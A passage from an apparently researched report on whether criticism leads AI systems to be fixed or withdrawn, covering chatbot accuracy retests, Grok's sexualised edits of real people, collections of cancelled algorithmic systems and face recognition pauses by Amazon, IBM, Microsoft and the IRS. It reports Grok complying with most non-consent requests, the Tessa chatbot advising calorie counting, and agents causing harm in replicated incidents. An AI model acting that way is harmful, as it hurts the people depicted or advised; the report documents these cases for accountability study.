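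Several details weaken the case that the BBC's criticism caused the improvement. Gemini's accuracy improved most, but it was running on a newer model by the second round. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times and became no more accurate, although its sourcing improved. The BBC had also switched from paid or business versions of some products to free ones. It had criticised all four assistants, so there was no uncriticised product for comparison.

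NewsGuard (2025), which rates the reliability of news sites, inadvertently tried something like the naming experiment. For a year it published chatbots' average results without saying which company had scored what. Over that year the share of answers repeating false news claims rose from 18% to 35%. In September 2025 it named the companies for the first time. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the figure at just over 28% by January 2026.

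The scores vary too much from month to month to show that the naming had an effect. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives 20% for July, a month before the 35% score. The chatbots had also begun searching the web and stopped declining to answer, which raised the scores over the year for reasons unrelated to criticism. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports better results from 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, but it used a different test.

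Publicizing a fault does not guarantee that it will be fixed. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) re-created publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and found that five current models still caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with 0% to 1% in matched controls.

The most direct retests have been of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. After worldwide criticism that people were using it to undress women and children in photographs, Musk's social network X announced restrictions on 14 January 2026. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis".

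Nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves to Grok and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person pictured had not consented. Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 about two weeks later. With samples this small, the fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, so a stricter product was feasible. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualised images at the same rate.

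Grok still made some sexualised images of real people on X after the restrictions. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled public conversations with Grok on X from 19 February to 27 March and examined about 50,000 in which it had made an image. About 3% contained a sexualised image of a real person who had not consented, and the share stayed steady throughout. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals. The sampling began five weeks after the restrictions, so it cannot show how much they had reduced the number of such images. A sample collected in the same way in early January would have made that comparison possible.

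## Counts of AI systems that were contested or withdrawn

Retests examine one product closely, but they cannot show how often criticism leads to a system being withdrawn. Since 2022, four research teams have collected many cases to study that question or a similar one. Withdrawal rates range from 4% in one collection to 100% in another, largely because each team used a different rule to select its cases. The reasons the researchers found for withdrawals are more informative than the rates.

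### Cancelled government systems

For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues looked only for automated decision systems that governments had paused or cancelled. These systems are software that makes or supports official decisions, such as whom to investigate for benefit fraud. Working mostly in 2020, the researchers asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports and government documents. They found 61 cases in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, including 32 in policing and law and 12 in welfare and benefits.

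The researchers noted every factor that influenced each decision, so one system can count under several reasons.

| Reason for pausing or cancelling | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
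| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Supplier stopped offering the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The entries add up to 147, or about 2.4 reasons per system, and one reason often leads to another. A case in Los Angeles involved both civil society criticism and a government review. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition researched how two police prediction programmes affected Black and Latino residents and called for the inspector general to review them. The review found a range of problems, and the police suspended one programme in 2019 and the other, PredPol, in 2020. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, police tested prediction software called PRECOBS for about four years, invited an independent evaluation and decided not to adopt it. Redden and colleagues present that case as good practice by the agency and mention no campaign.

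Civil society criticism played a part in 26 of the 61 decisions (43%). Campaigners also contributed to some of the 19 legal cases. Nine of these were city council bans on face recognition or predictive policing, which followed years of campaigning. Most of the other ten were lawsuits by people the systems had harmed, or by unions and civil liberties groups.

In 31 of the 61 cases, governments cancelled a system they had already put into use. In another 12, they had at least begun to investigate or develop a system but had not put it into use. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums that came before any known deployment, although Redden and colleagues suspect that some of the police forces had already tried the software through outside suppliers.

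The main weakness of the collection is that it includes only cancelled systems. Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, known as robodebt, sent out thousands of incorrect demands for nearly four years despite critical reviews, news coverage and a campaign called Not My Debt. It is on the list because the government eventually stopped it, and a similar scheme that continued despite criticism would be missing. If critics had also attacked 43% of the systems that governments kept, the 26 cases would be no evidence that criticism makes cancellation more likely.

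The search method probably also raised the 43%. Few governments publish a register of their automated systems, so researchers learn of a cancellation mainly when someone draws public attention to it. A keyword search is likely to miss a tool that an agency quietly dropped because it was useless.

### Forty campaigns in six phases

Johnson and colleagues collected 40 systems, of which owners or governments had ended 24 by the time of writing. The other 16 were still in use. They drew the cases from three incident databases, published research, conversations with experts and web searches aimed at countries outside the West, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new kinds of event. That is a sensible way to learn how campaigns unfold, but the 60% of systems that ended reflects how the cases were selected and is weak evidence about campaigns in general.

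The definition of withdrawal is also broad. A system counts if at least one user dropped it, so PredPol is included although only some of its police customers gave it up.

Johnson and colleagues divide a campaign into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The phases can repeat or overlap, and some campaigns skip one. The case of Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) in the United States, went through them in about a week.

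The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) released its chatbot Tessa in February 2022 to help people cope with worries about food and their bodies. In May 2023, the broadcaster NPR reported that NEDA had dismissed its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and intended to send people to Tessa instead. Five days later, an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as to count calories.

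In the diagnosis phase, critics collect further evidence. This took little effort for Tessa, a chatbot that anyone could open and try. It took far more when Missouri proposed an algorithm to decide who qualified for home care. To estimate how many people would no longer qualify, legal aid groups and researchers had to work with nurses, who filled out assessments for 1,200 patients.

The activist's post went viral at once. A NEDA vice-president commented that the activist was lying and asked for proof, then deleted the comment and retracted it when other users objected. Two days after the post, NEDA announced that it would shut Tessa down.

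Death covers what happens to a system and its effects after it is withdrawn. Johnson and colleagues found that the owners of most withdrawn systems that had been in use did not revisit earlier decisions. Companies did not re-screen job applicants whom an algorithm had rejected, and agencies did not reopen child welfare cases that a risk score had helped to close. Compensation was rare. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in the same position.

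The evidence that critics prompted NEDA to act on Tessa is strong. NEDA acted within two days, right after denying the problem, and Johnson and colleagues cite coverage of Tessa among the cases where owners gave the harm as a main reason. It is less clear that there was a campaign, because a single activist published the evidence and a crowd took it up, which is closer to a backlash. Johnson and colleagues call all 40 cases campaigns, so their 24 withdrawals include some that did not follow an organised campaign.

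Comparing the quick cases with the slow ones is more useful than counting the total. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that agencies use on people who may not know about them. Standalone chatbots were easier to switch off than software that other procedures depended on. When courts struck down algorithms for allocating care, officials had to rush to train human assessors. Publicity also helped. Oregon had been piloting a tool for screening child welfare reports for four years when it halted the tool within about two weeks of an Associated Press story.

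Lawsuits took much longer. Lawyers for disabled residents of Idaho spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. But only a court or new legislation could force an uncooperative owner to stop using an AI system.

### Withdrawals among recorded incidents

A much larger collection gives a much lower rate. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) used the AIAAIC Repository, a public list of incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the column recording how the responsible organisation responded for 13 words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal". Of the 143 entries this returned, they removed 52, either because no AI system was involved or because the owner had only altered the system or later brought it back. That left 91 withdrawals between 2016 and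 2025.

Chappidi and Singh then recorded what had contributed to each case. Ethical concerns, chiefly bias and privacy, contributed to 81 of the 91. Outside criticism, which they call stakeholder feedback, contributed to about half (48 according to their text, 45 according to their table). The text and table differ more on other categories, such as problems inside the organisation, with three cases in the text and ten in the table. These judgements are hard to make from news reports, so small differences between categories mean little.

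The arithmetic is simple:

- withdrawn: 91 ÷ 2,109 = 4.3%
- withdrawn with outside criticism: 48 ÷ 2,109 = 2.3% (or 2.1% with the table's 45)

The 48 withdrawals make up about 2% of the 2,109 entries, but this is not the success rate of campaigns against AI systems. The entries include incidents over which nobody campaigned, and some that did not involve AI. Campaigners may also have wanted something other than a withdrawal, such as compensation, a repair or a new law. The 48 withdrawals are not a reliable count of campaign victories either, because outside criticism here includes newspaper investigations and angry social media posts as well as organised campaigns.

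Calculating a success rate requires the number of campaigns that demanded withdrawal, which nobody has counted. If one incident in ten drew such a campaign, and campaigns led to all 48 withdrawals, then 48 of about 211 campaigns would have succeeded, a rate of 23%. If only one incident in twenty drew a campaign, the rate would be 46%. Both shares of incidents are hypothetical, and the available data are consistent with either.

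Chappidi and Singh suspected that incident lists give a skewed view of why projects end, since projects abandoned internally seldom become incidents, so they surveyed people who build or manage AI systems. The 28 usable responses included 12 projects that organisations had dropped and five that respondents thought their organisations should have dropped but did not.

The answers look very different from the repository. Technical problems, such as poor data or weak performance, were a factor in 14 of the 17 projects, shortages of money, time or skill in nine, and ethical concerns in three. Feedback from stakeholders was a factor in eight, but much of it came from consultations that the organisations themselves had held. Resistance from users appears in only one of the detailed answers on the 12 dropped projects.

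The survey is very small, and its respondents were volunteers from the researchers' professional networks, but it suggests that many AI projects end before any outsider could object to them.

### Why some disputes end quickly

Pi and colleagues studied why some disputes win concessions and others stall. They began with 87 candidate cases, including some from Johnson and colleagues, and kept 43 in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable target. That rule is closer to a definition of a campaign than an incident list is, but it also includes regulators' investigations and individual complaints, such as that of the passenger who took Air Canada to a tribunal after its chatbot misled him about a fare.

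Their case table records a withdrawal in 16 disputes, or 37%. Some of these withdrawals are doubtful. For example, Idaho has still not fully replaced its care formula, and the robotaxi company Cruise recalled its cars to update their software after one dragged a pedestrian.

One of five factors that recurred in the cases is whether people can trace the harm to somebody. Job applicants sued Workday, a maker of recruitment software, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against them. But thousands of applicants had applied to many different employers, and Workday argued that it only supplied the software. The case is unresolved.

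Coalitions and visibility also matter, because they make it harder to do nothing. Survivors of fake sexual images and public interest groups campaigned together for the Take It Down Act of 2025, the American law against such images. But Pi and colleagues found that some large, well-organised coalitions failed because their targets had little reason to change.

The third factor is the target's costs and alternatives. Character.AI had an easy alternative, age checks, while the authorities responsible for face recognition in São Paulo's metro argued that abandoning the system would cost more than keeping it.

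A formal win only changes things if it is enforced. Authors who sued the AI company Anthropic over pirated books could rely on American copyright law, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files.

The last factor is how campaigners frame their objection. Teachers in Houston could not inspect the formula that rated them because the school district said it was a trade secret. They argued that judging people by a score they could not challenge was unfair, which avoided a technical dispute they could not win. In 2017 the district agreed not to use the scores for dismissals when teachers could not challenge them.

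Pi and colleagues think that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another, and that each factor's importance changes over time. Idaho is their main example. When the state claimed that its formula was a trade secret, the residents who had sued in 2012 changed their argument, saying the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. This change helped produce the 2017 settlement. Enforcement then became the obstacle, and in March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt and appointed an official to supervise it.

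Four disputes ended within a year: Tessa, the British A-level grades, Stanford's vaccine allocation and Lee-Luda, a South Korean chatbot.

In August 2020, during the pandemic, an algorithm set nearly 40% of British school-leavers' grades below their teachers' assessments, with state schools hit hardest. The prime minister called the results "robust". Students protested in the streets, others threatened legal action, and within days the government replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' assessments. Exam boards regraded everyone, one of the few times an algorithm's owner has reversed its past decisions in bulk.

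The protests were probably a major cause of the government's reversal. The government had just been defending the system, yet it gave the students what they demanded almost at once, and the legal threats grew out of the same complaint. The teachers' assessments gave ministers a ready replacement. Without them, the government would have had to find another way to grade a whole year group just before university places were due.

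In December 2020, an algorithm at Stanford's hospitals allotted only seven of the first 5,000 Covid-19 vaccine doses to residents, the junior doctors who work on the wards. The residents protested, and within days Stanford apologised and put people in charge of the allocation. In January 2021, the start-up Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee-Luda 20 days after launch. The chatbot had insulted gay and disabled people, and Scatter Lab had built it with private messages from a dating app without the users' consent.

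In all four cases the harm was immediate, it was clear who was responsible, and they could stop without giving up much. The disputes that stalled lacked these advantages. Besides the São Paulo metro, Pi and colleagues name the staff protests over Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, and the 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause training their strongest models. Critics in these cases warned mostly of future harm, and their demands threatened something the target badly wanted to keep. Pi and colleagues advise such campaigners to build up evidence and secure procedural safeguards before demanding withdrawal.

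The advice is reasonable, but the same collection shows that a campaign can win quickly before any harm has happened. In Peculiar, Missouri, residents learned in early 2024 of plans for a $1.5 billion data centre. By October the town's board had removed data centres from its list of permitted land uses, which ended the project. The decision was made by local politicians, who could refuse the developer and lose little themselves. That suggests that how much the target stands to lose matters more than when the harm happens.

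Pi and colleagues also derived the five factors from the same cases they are meant to explain. After a dispute ends quickly, it is easy to conclude that the target had a cheap alternative. A fairer test would score new disputes on the five factors at the start and check the predictions later. Speed is also a poor sign of success. Thirteen of the 43 disputes ended in the year they began, and in three of those, including the pause letter, the target made no real concession.

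### Repairs and returns

HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed face analysis from its product but kept selling it. Chappidi and Singh left HireVue out of their count of 91 for that reason. Pi and colleagues count the removal of a contested feature as a withdrawal, so HireVue would fit their definition, although it is not among their cases.

The face analysis ended, but the screening continued. This gave people who objected to software reading applicants' faces everything they had asked for, but those who objected to software judging applicants at all got only a modified product. Their campaign may also have become harder, since the product's most conspicuous feature was gone. A count that includes only outcomes, and not what people demanded, would record both results the same way.

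The counts also differ on whether a system must end everywhere. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued to run them in Pittsburgh, so Chappidi and Singh excluded the case. It would have counted under Johnson and colleagues' rule, which requires a system to end in at least one place.

Counts of withdrawn systems can also become outdated, because some systems return. Scatter Lab released a new version of Lee-Luda in 2022, a year after suspending the old one, along with an AI ethics checklist. Malta stopped its Safe City video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. After Palo Alto dropped PredPol, public records requests revealed that the company had contracts with dozens of other cities, many of them previously undisclosed.

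A withdrawn system can return most easily when its seller and user are different organisations. If a police department cancels a contract, the supplier still owns the software and can offer it to the next department. Johnson and colleagues point out that suppliers often escape liability too. When the Arkansas care algorithm failed in court, the state paid the whole settlement, not the organisation that had developed the algorithm. A campaign against one customer leaves the supplier's business mostly intact unless it deters other customers.

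Some dropped systems return for reasons unrelated to evading critics. Many of the practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey expected their organisations to resume dropped projects once they had more time or staff. Others had found it easier to buy a similar tool from outside. Missouri postponed its home-care algorithm after critics found errors in it, then adopted it in October 2024. Fewer people have lost coverage than early estimates suggested, so the delay may have been worthwhile even though it didn't stop the system.

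None of the four teams measured how often withdrawn systems return. Chappidi and Singh call a return likely, and Johnson and colleagues describe a growing number of examples. Checking the repository's 91 withdrawals each year would give a rate and take little work.

### Where the collections agree and clash

| Collection | Cases gathered | Counts as withdrawn | Share withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
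| Redden and colleagues | 61 government systems | Paused, cancelled or banned in advance | 100%, by design |
| Johnson and colleagues | 40 campaigns | Ended in at least one place | 60% |
| Pi and colleagues | 43 disputes | System or contested feature suspended or ended | 37% |
| Chappidi and Singh | 2,109 recorded incidents | Ended, and neither altered nor brought back | 4% |

The shares cannot be averaged, and the collections overlap. At least 17 of Pi and colleagues' 43 disputes also appear in Johnson and colleagues' study, and several government systems appear in three of the four collections. Agreement between the studies is therefore sometimes based on the same cases.

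Sources sometimes differ on what led to a system's withdrawal. New Zealand, for example, dropped a plan to predict which children were at risk of abuse. Johnson and colleagues write that the responsible minister stopped it after research for its ethics approval raised major concerns. Pi and colleagues describe a media backlash in 2015 over treating children like "lab rats", and say the plan was finally abandoned after it. Redden and colleagues cite the case as an example of a government responding to criticism.

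Outside criticism accompanied roughly half of the withdrawals in the two collections that counted it, 43% in Redden and colleagues' and about 50% in Chappidi and Singh's. The evidence is also fairly consistent that public attention speeds up decisions, and that courts are slow but can compel unwilling owners to act. Most recorded withdrawals came after deployment, including 85% of those in Chappidi and Singh's repository cases, partly because outsiders seldom hear of a system earlier.

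The sources disagree most about why owners withdraw AI systems. In the government cases, doubts about effectiveness were the most common reason, cited in 31 of 61, while the government's own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias figured in only 13. In the incident repository, ethical concerns were more common, figuring in 81 of 91 cases, compared with 26 for technical problems by the count in the text. The practitioners' survey results agree with the government cases.

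Much of the difference comes from the sources. People add entries to an incident repository because something harmful or controversial happened, so almost all entries involve ethical concerns. Redden and colleagues relied more on official documents, in which agencies gave their own explanations. An agency accused of discrimination may prefer the less embarrassing, and often true, explanation that its software did not work well enough.

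## Face recognition for police and government agencies

Campaigners have claimed two large victories over face recognition in the United States. In June 2020 IBM said it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law. In February 2022 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, dropped a plan to require face scans for access to parts of its website. Police could still buy face recognition from other companies after the 2020 decisions, whereas the IRS decision applied to everyone who used the service.

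Police and tax officials use face recognition differently. An investigator usually compares a picture of an unknown person, such as a frame from a security camera, with a database of known faces. The software returns likely matches, which an officer should check. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warns customers that its software only estimates the likelihood that two pictures show the same person. The IRS planned a simpler comparison, between a taxpayer's live picture and the photograph on their identity document.

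### Two years of pressure on Amazon

Amazon sells face recognition as part of Rekognition, an image-analysis service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2020) dates the campaign to 2018, when it revealed that Amazon was secretly selling the service to police. It then led a coalition that demanded an end to those sales. The ACLU also used Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with mug shots, and the service wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon disputed the test (Vanian, 2020). In 2019 it also disputed the follow-up to Gender Shades.

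Some of the pressure on Amazon came from its own workers, who wanted it to stop selling to police, according to Associated Press' *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* reports that shareholders voted on several proposals about Rekognition and other surveillance products on 27 May 2020.

Amazon did not publicly give way to campaigners before it suspended police sales of Rekognition in June 2020. Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, defended police use of the software that February, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*. Amazon's 2022 proxy statement describes an extensive review in early 2020 of its legal terms for law enforcement, for which it consulted police customers and civil society groups. Amazon would have had little reason to do that work if it had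 expected to suspend police sales by June. Campaigners had therefore probably won some tighter conditions by early 2020, before Amazon changed its mind about the sales.

### Four days in June

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police racism spread across the country. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told five members of Congress in a letter that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (IBM, 2020). They had just introduced a police reform bill. Krishna named Floyd and two other Black people who had recently been killed. He opposed the use of any supplier's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a national debate on whether police should use face recognition at all. He did not mention any campaign. IBM also stopped developing and researching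 face recognition, according to Digital Trends' *IBM will no longer develop or research facial recognition tech*.

Amazon followed on 10 June with a two-paragraph post, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. The company said that Congress appeared ready to regulate and that a year might give Congress enough time to do so. Pisani (2020), in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, pointed out that Amazon did not say why it was acting at that moment.

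The next day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell face recognition to American police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (The Next Web, *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules*, 2020). Smith said that Microsoft supplied no American police department at the time (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020), so the pledge ended no existing contracts. When an interviewer asked about federal law enforcement, he promised only that Microsoft would not provide the technology where it would lead to bias, FedScoop reported.

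| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 8 June 2020 | 10 June 2020 | 11 June 2020 |
| What it gave up | General-purpose face recognition and analysis software | Police use of its face recognition | Future sales to American police departments |
| How long | No end date | One year, later "until further notice" | Until a national law |
| Stated reason | Racial justice and human rights | Time for Congress to write rules | Need for a national law |
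| What it left open | Software for specific purposes | Searches for missing children and trafficking victims | Sales to federal agencies |

### How much the campaign contributed

Campaigners demanded that Amazon permanently stop selling face recognition to police, but Amazon only paused sales for one year. *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* (Thorbecke, 2020) reports that several groups dismissed the pause as a "public relations stunt". The timing suggests that the protests over George Floyd's death triggered it, since Amazon had resisted the campaign for two years and then yielded 16 days after he died. The protests are a separate cause from the campaign because the protesters' demands concerned policing in general, not any software company.

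The protests explain the timing of the companies' decisions better than they explain why the companies singled out face recognition. Technology companies sold police many things in 2020, and Krishna's letter recommended some of them, including body cameras and data analytics. Face recognition was different because researchers and campaigners had spent two years publishing evidence of racial disparities in its errors. In Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, Isedua Oribhabor, an analyst at the digital rights group, argued that Amazon's move only appeared sudden.

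The published audits had named IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, the three companies that pulled back, which also suggests that the campaign influenced them. Clearview AI, a specialist that matches faces against photographs collected from the web, went through the same summer of protest and still sells to government agencies. The comparison is imperfect, because the other three earn most of their money outside face recognition and have famous names to protect. By King's account of boycotts, such companies have more to lose from bad publicity, whoever is behind it. Each announcement also made it harder for the remaining companies to hold out.

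Amazon's decision can be only partly credited to the campaign. It went some way towards meeting the campaign's demand, but Amazon gave a different reason for it, and would probably have kept selling to police under its new terms if the protests hadn't happened. The campaign probably determined what Amazon gave up, and the protests probably determined when.

Attribution is also partial for IBM. Its letter cited racial injustice, which was the campaigners' broad complaint, but did not mention any campaign. The letter said IBM "no longer offers" the technology, so the company may have stopped selling it some time earlier. Attribution is closer to weak for Microsoft, which had been asking for federal rules since 2018. Its pledge repeated that position and did not end any sales.

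### The extension of May 2021

On 18 May 2021 Amazon extended its pause "until further notice". A week earlier MediaJustice, Fight for the Future and more than 20 other organisations had launched a campaign called Eyes on Amazon, which demanded a permanent end to sales to police. In Fight for the Future's *Civil rights groups score Amazon win*, the group's deputy director, Evan Greer, said that Amazon had acted only because of such demands.

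The one-week gap is weak evidence for that claim. The original pause was due to expire in June, so Amazon had to announce something within weeks whether or not anyone campaigned. The coalition had planned its week of action for 7 to 11 June, around the anniversary. Congress had also not passed the rules Amazon said it was waiting for, which alone would have justified an extension. Amazon gave no reason for the extension.

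The new campaign therefore seems to have contributed little on its own. The longer campaign probably mattered more, since Amazon would have faced a large and well-organised coalition if it had resumed police sales in June 2021. Greer complained that "until further notice" allowed Amazon to resume whenever it liked.

### What Amazon's pause covers in 2026

On paper, Amazon has not resumed those sales. The AWS service terms, as updated in May 2026, still contain the moratorium, but it is narrower than the 2020 announcement suggested. It covers only police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Police may use the feature to look for missing people.

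Amazon narrowed the moratorium soon after announcing it. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of the terms and found no mention of the moratorium on 24 June 2020. The version of 26 June included it but limited it to criminal investigations. Amazon told the magazine that it was false to suggest it had relaxed the moratorium. That is accurate if the contract wording is the starting point, but readers of the 10 June post could not have known about the limit.

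In the terms, the moratorium covers "police departments", but a separate set of rules covers any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. Such an agency must train its staff, have a trained person examine the evidence before acting, and publicly disclose its use of face comparison. These rules would have little purpose if the moratorium applied to every such agency, so the terms probably still allow some of them, perhaps federal ones, to use the feature.

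It is unclear whether Amazon's moratorium covers the FBI. The agency began a trial of Rekognition in early 2018, according to Biometric Update's *FBI trialing Amazon facial biometrics for video processing*. In January 2024 the Justice Department listed an FBI project with Rekognition as in its "initiation" phase, and neither the department nor Amazon would clarify whether it included face recognition, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. The official summary mentioned searching images for nudity, weapons and explosives. When Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium extended to the FBI, Amazon replied that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation.

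Outsiders have few ways to check whether customers obey the terms. Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleges in a British lawsuit that the company sold Rekognition's face recognition to police in the United Kingdom, which Amazon denies, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Amazon may not always know either. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians for use with Rekognition. An AWS spokesperson replied that the company had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. The police moratorium does not cover armies, but if Amazon cannot see what its customers are doing, it must also struggle to notice a police department breaking the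 rule.

In response to the report, a group called Amazon Worker Intifada launched two petitions, one for staff and one for the public, calling on Amazon to stop selling face recognition to Israel, according to *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026).

Microsoft made its pledge conditional on a national law, and Congress has not passed one. In September 2026, five members reintroduced a bill that would bar federal agencies from acquiring face recognition systems and withhold some grants from states without similar bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*).

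### The suppliers that took over

Smith warned in 2020 that the companies' decisions would be less effective if other suppliers did not follow, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM*. Clearview AI was one supplier that did not follow. *Clearview stories*, by Cushing and Masnick, reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, has spent heavily on Clearview's software. It also describes a leaked document, obtained by the news site 404 Media, showing that officials across ICE have access to face recognition apps.

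An agency may start using face recognition before the public learns much about it. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, a smaller buyer, published a notice seeking six face recognition accounts for missing-person investigations. Its records show that Clearview was already running there months earlier, according to Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*.

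It is hard to establish how widely police use face recognition. TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech* noted that even in 2020 it was unclear how many forces used Rekognition, so nobody can calculate how many searches Amazon's pause prevented. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that the FBI's listed AI uses rose from 19 in 2024 to 50 in 2025, including face recognition, and that the agency had not completed the required risk steps for any of its high-impact uses.

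Police outside the United States are also using the technology more openly. In November 2026, Sussex Police used live face recognition in Brighton, scanning people as they walked past a camera, and stopped four people, according to Crow's Nest's *At least eight Arizona law enforcement…* (2026).

Wrongful arrests have also continued. Mills reports that in 2026 the ACLU filed two lawsuits over mistaken matches, one in Maryland in April and one in Florida in June. Crow's Nest reports that a federal judge denied a detective immunity over an arrest that relied on face recognition, so the person arrested can pursue the detective in court.

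Police and suppliers argue that face recognition finds people whom officers would otherwise miss. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, the FBI collected a petabyte of data from phones and cameras. Eight staff per shift reviewed the video around the clock for three weeks. Software that sorts such footage could save time when an attacker may still be at large. In October 2026 a joint operation on Long Island located 34 missing children and teenagers, according to Clearview AI's press release *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation* (2026).

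A supplier's count of successes does not show how many of the children police would have found by other means. The argument is still a serious objection to a complete ban, which would also stop these searches. It is a weaker objection to a ban on use in criminal investigations. Amazon has exempted missing-person searches since 2020, so it is possible to allow them while refusing the uses that lead to wrongful arrests.

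Some campaigners reject that compromise. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, holds that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate (Guariglia 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

### The IRS and ID.me

In 2021 the IRS awarded an $86 million contract to ID.me, a company that verifies people's identities online. Starting in the summer of 2022, taxpayers would have had to verify their identity with ID.me's face recognition to use certain online services, according to EPIC's *Activists pushed the IRS to drop facial recognition* (2022), an extract from a CNN report.

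The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, campaigned against the plan with EPIC and Fight for the Future. The ACLU was also a vocal critic. The campaigners wrote opinion pieces, sent letters to the White House and ran online petitions, all calling for the IRS not to use face recognition. They warned that the technology could make errors for some groups and that hackers could steal the data. They also objected to ID.me itself, which critics accused of misrepresenting its technology and which was not bound by the same oversight rules as a government agency. The Next Web's *The campaign against IRS use of facial recognition is a model* (2022) describes these methods in detail.

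In February 2022 four members of Congress wrote to the IRS commissioner urging him to halt the plan. Hours later the IRS announced that it would "transition away" from the service. ID.me then said it would drop the face recognition requirement for all its government clients, which numbered in the dozens, according to EFF.

The IRS decision closely matched what the campaigners had demanded. The agency had probably been looking for a way to drop face recognition as criticism grew, and the lawmakers' letter may only have determined the timing.

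Officials also helped the campaign. Christine Wilson, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, objected that federal rules would require storing the face data for at least seven years. The General Services Administration, which runs the government's own login service, said it would not use face recognition for benefits and services until a rigorous review had shown it could do so fairly. Its decision made the IRS look at odds with the rest of government and showed that an agency could run a large login service without the technology.

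Some of that official pressure came from the campaign's own work. The groups had lobbied legislators as well as the IRS, and The Next Web reports that the uproar drew the politicians' attention. The campaigners' influence on Wilson and the General Services Administration is less clear, because both had their own reasons to care about privacy and fairness. Neither EFF nor The Next Web mentions cost, technical failure or any other motive within the IRS. But neither quotes the IRS giving the campaign as its reason, so attribution is partial, just short of strong.

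It is harder to judge how well the change has lasted, because these accounts date from February and March 2022, when taxpayers gained the right to refuse a face scan but ID.me remained a government supplier. EFF warned at the time that the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, might look elsewhere for biometric services. The practical test in 2026 is whether taxpayers who decline a scan can get into their accounts about as quickly as those who accept. If declining means a long wait, many people will choose the scan, and it will in practice be required again.

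### Sellers and buyers as targets

When Amazon stopped selling face comparison to police departments, the campaign had reduced the number of sellers, but the departments still wanted the technology and could buy it from others. The IRS changed the demand itself when it dropped its requirement, and no rival supplier could restore that demand without the agency's consent. Taxpayers have only one tax agency, so the new rule applied to all of them at once. ID.me then extended the change to its other government clients, whereas Amazon's pause did not affect Clearview's customers.

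The IRS was also an easier target than the police. It could verify identities in other ways, and the scans would have inconvenienced nearly every voter. A police force that gives up face recognition loses a tool it values, and the people the technology misidentifies are few and often have little political influence.

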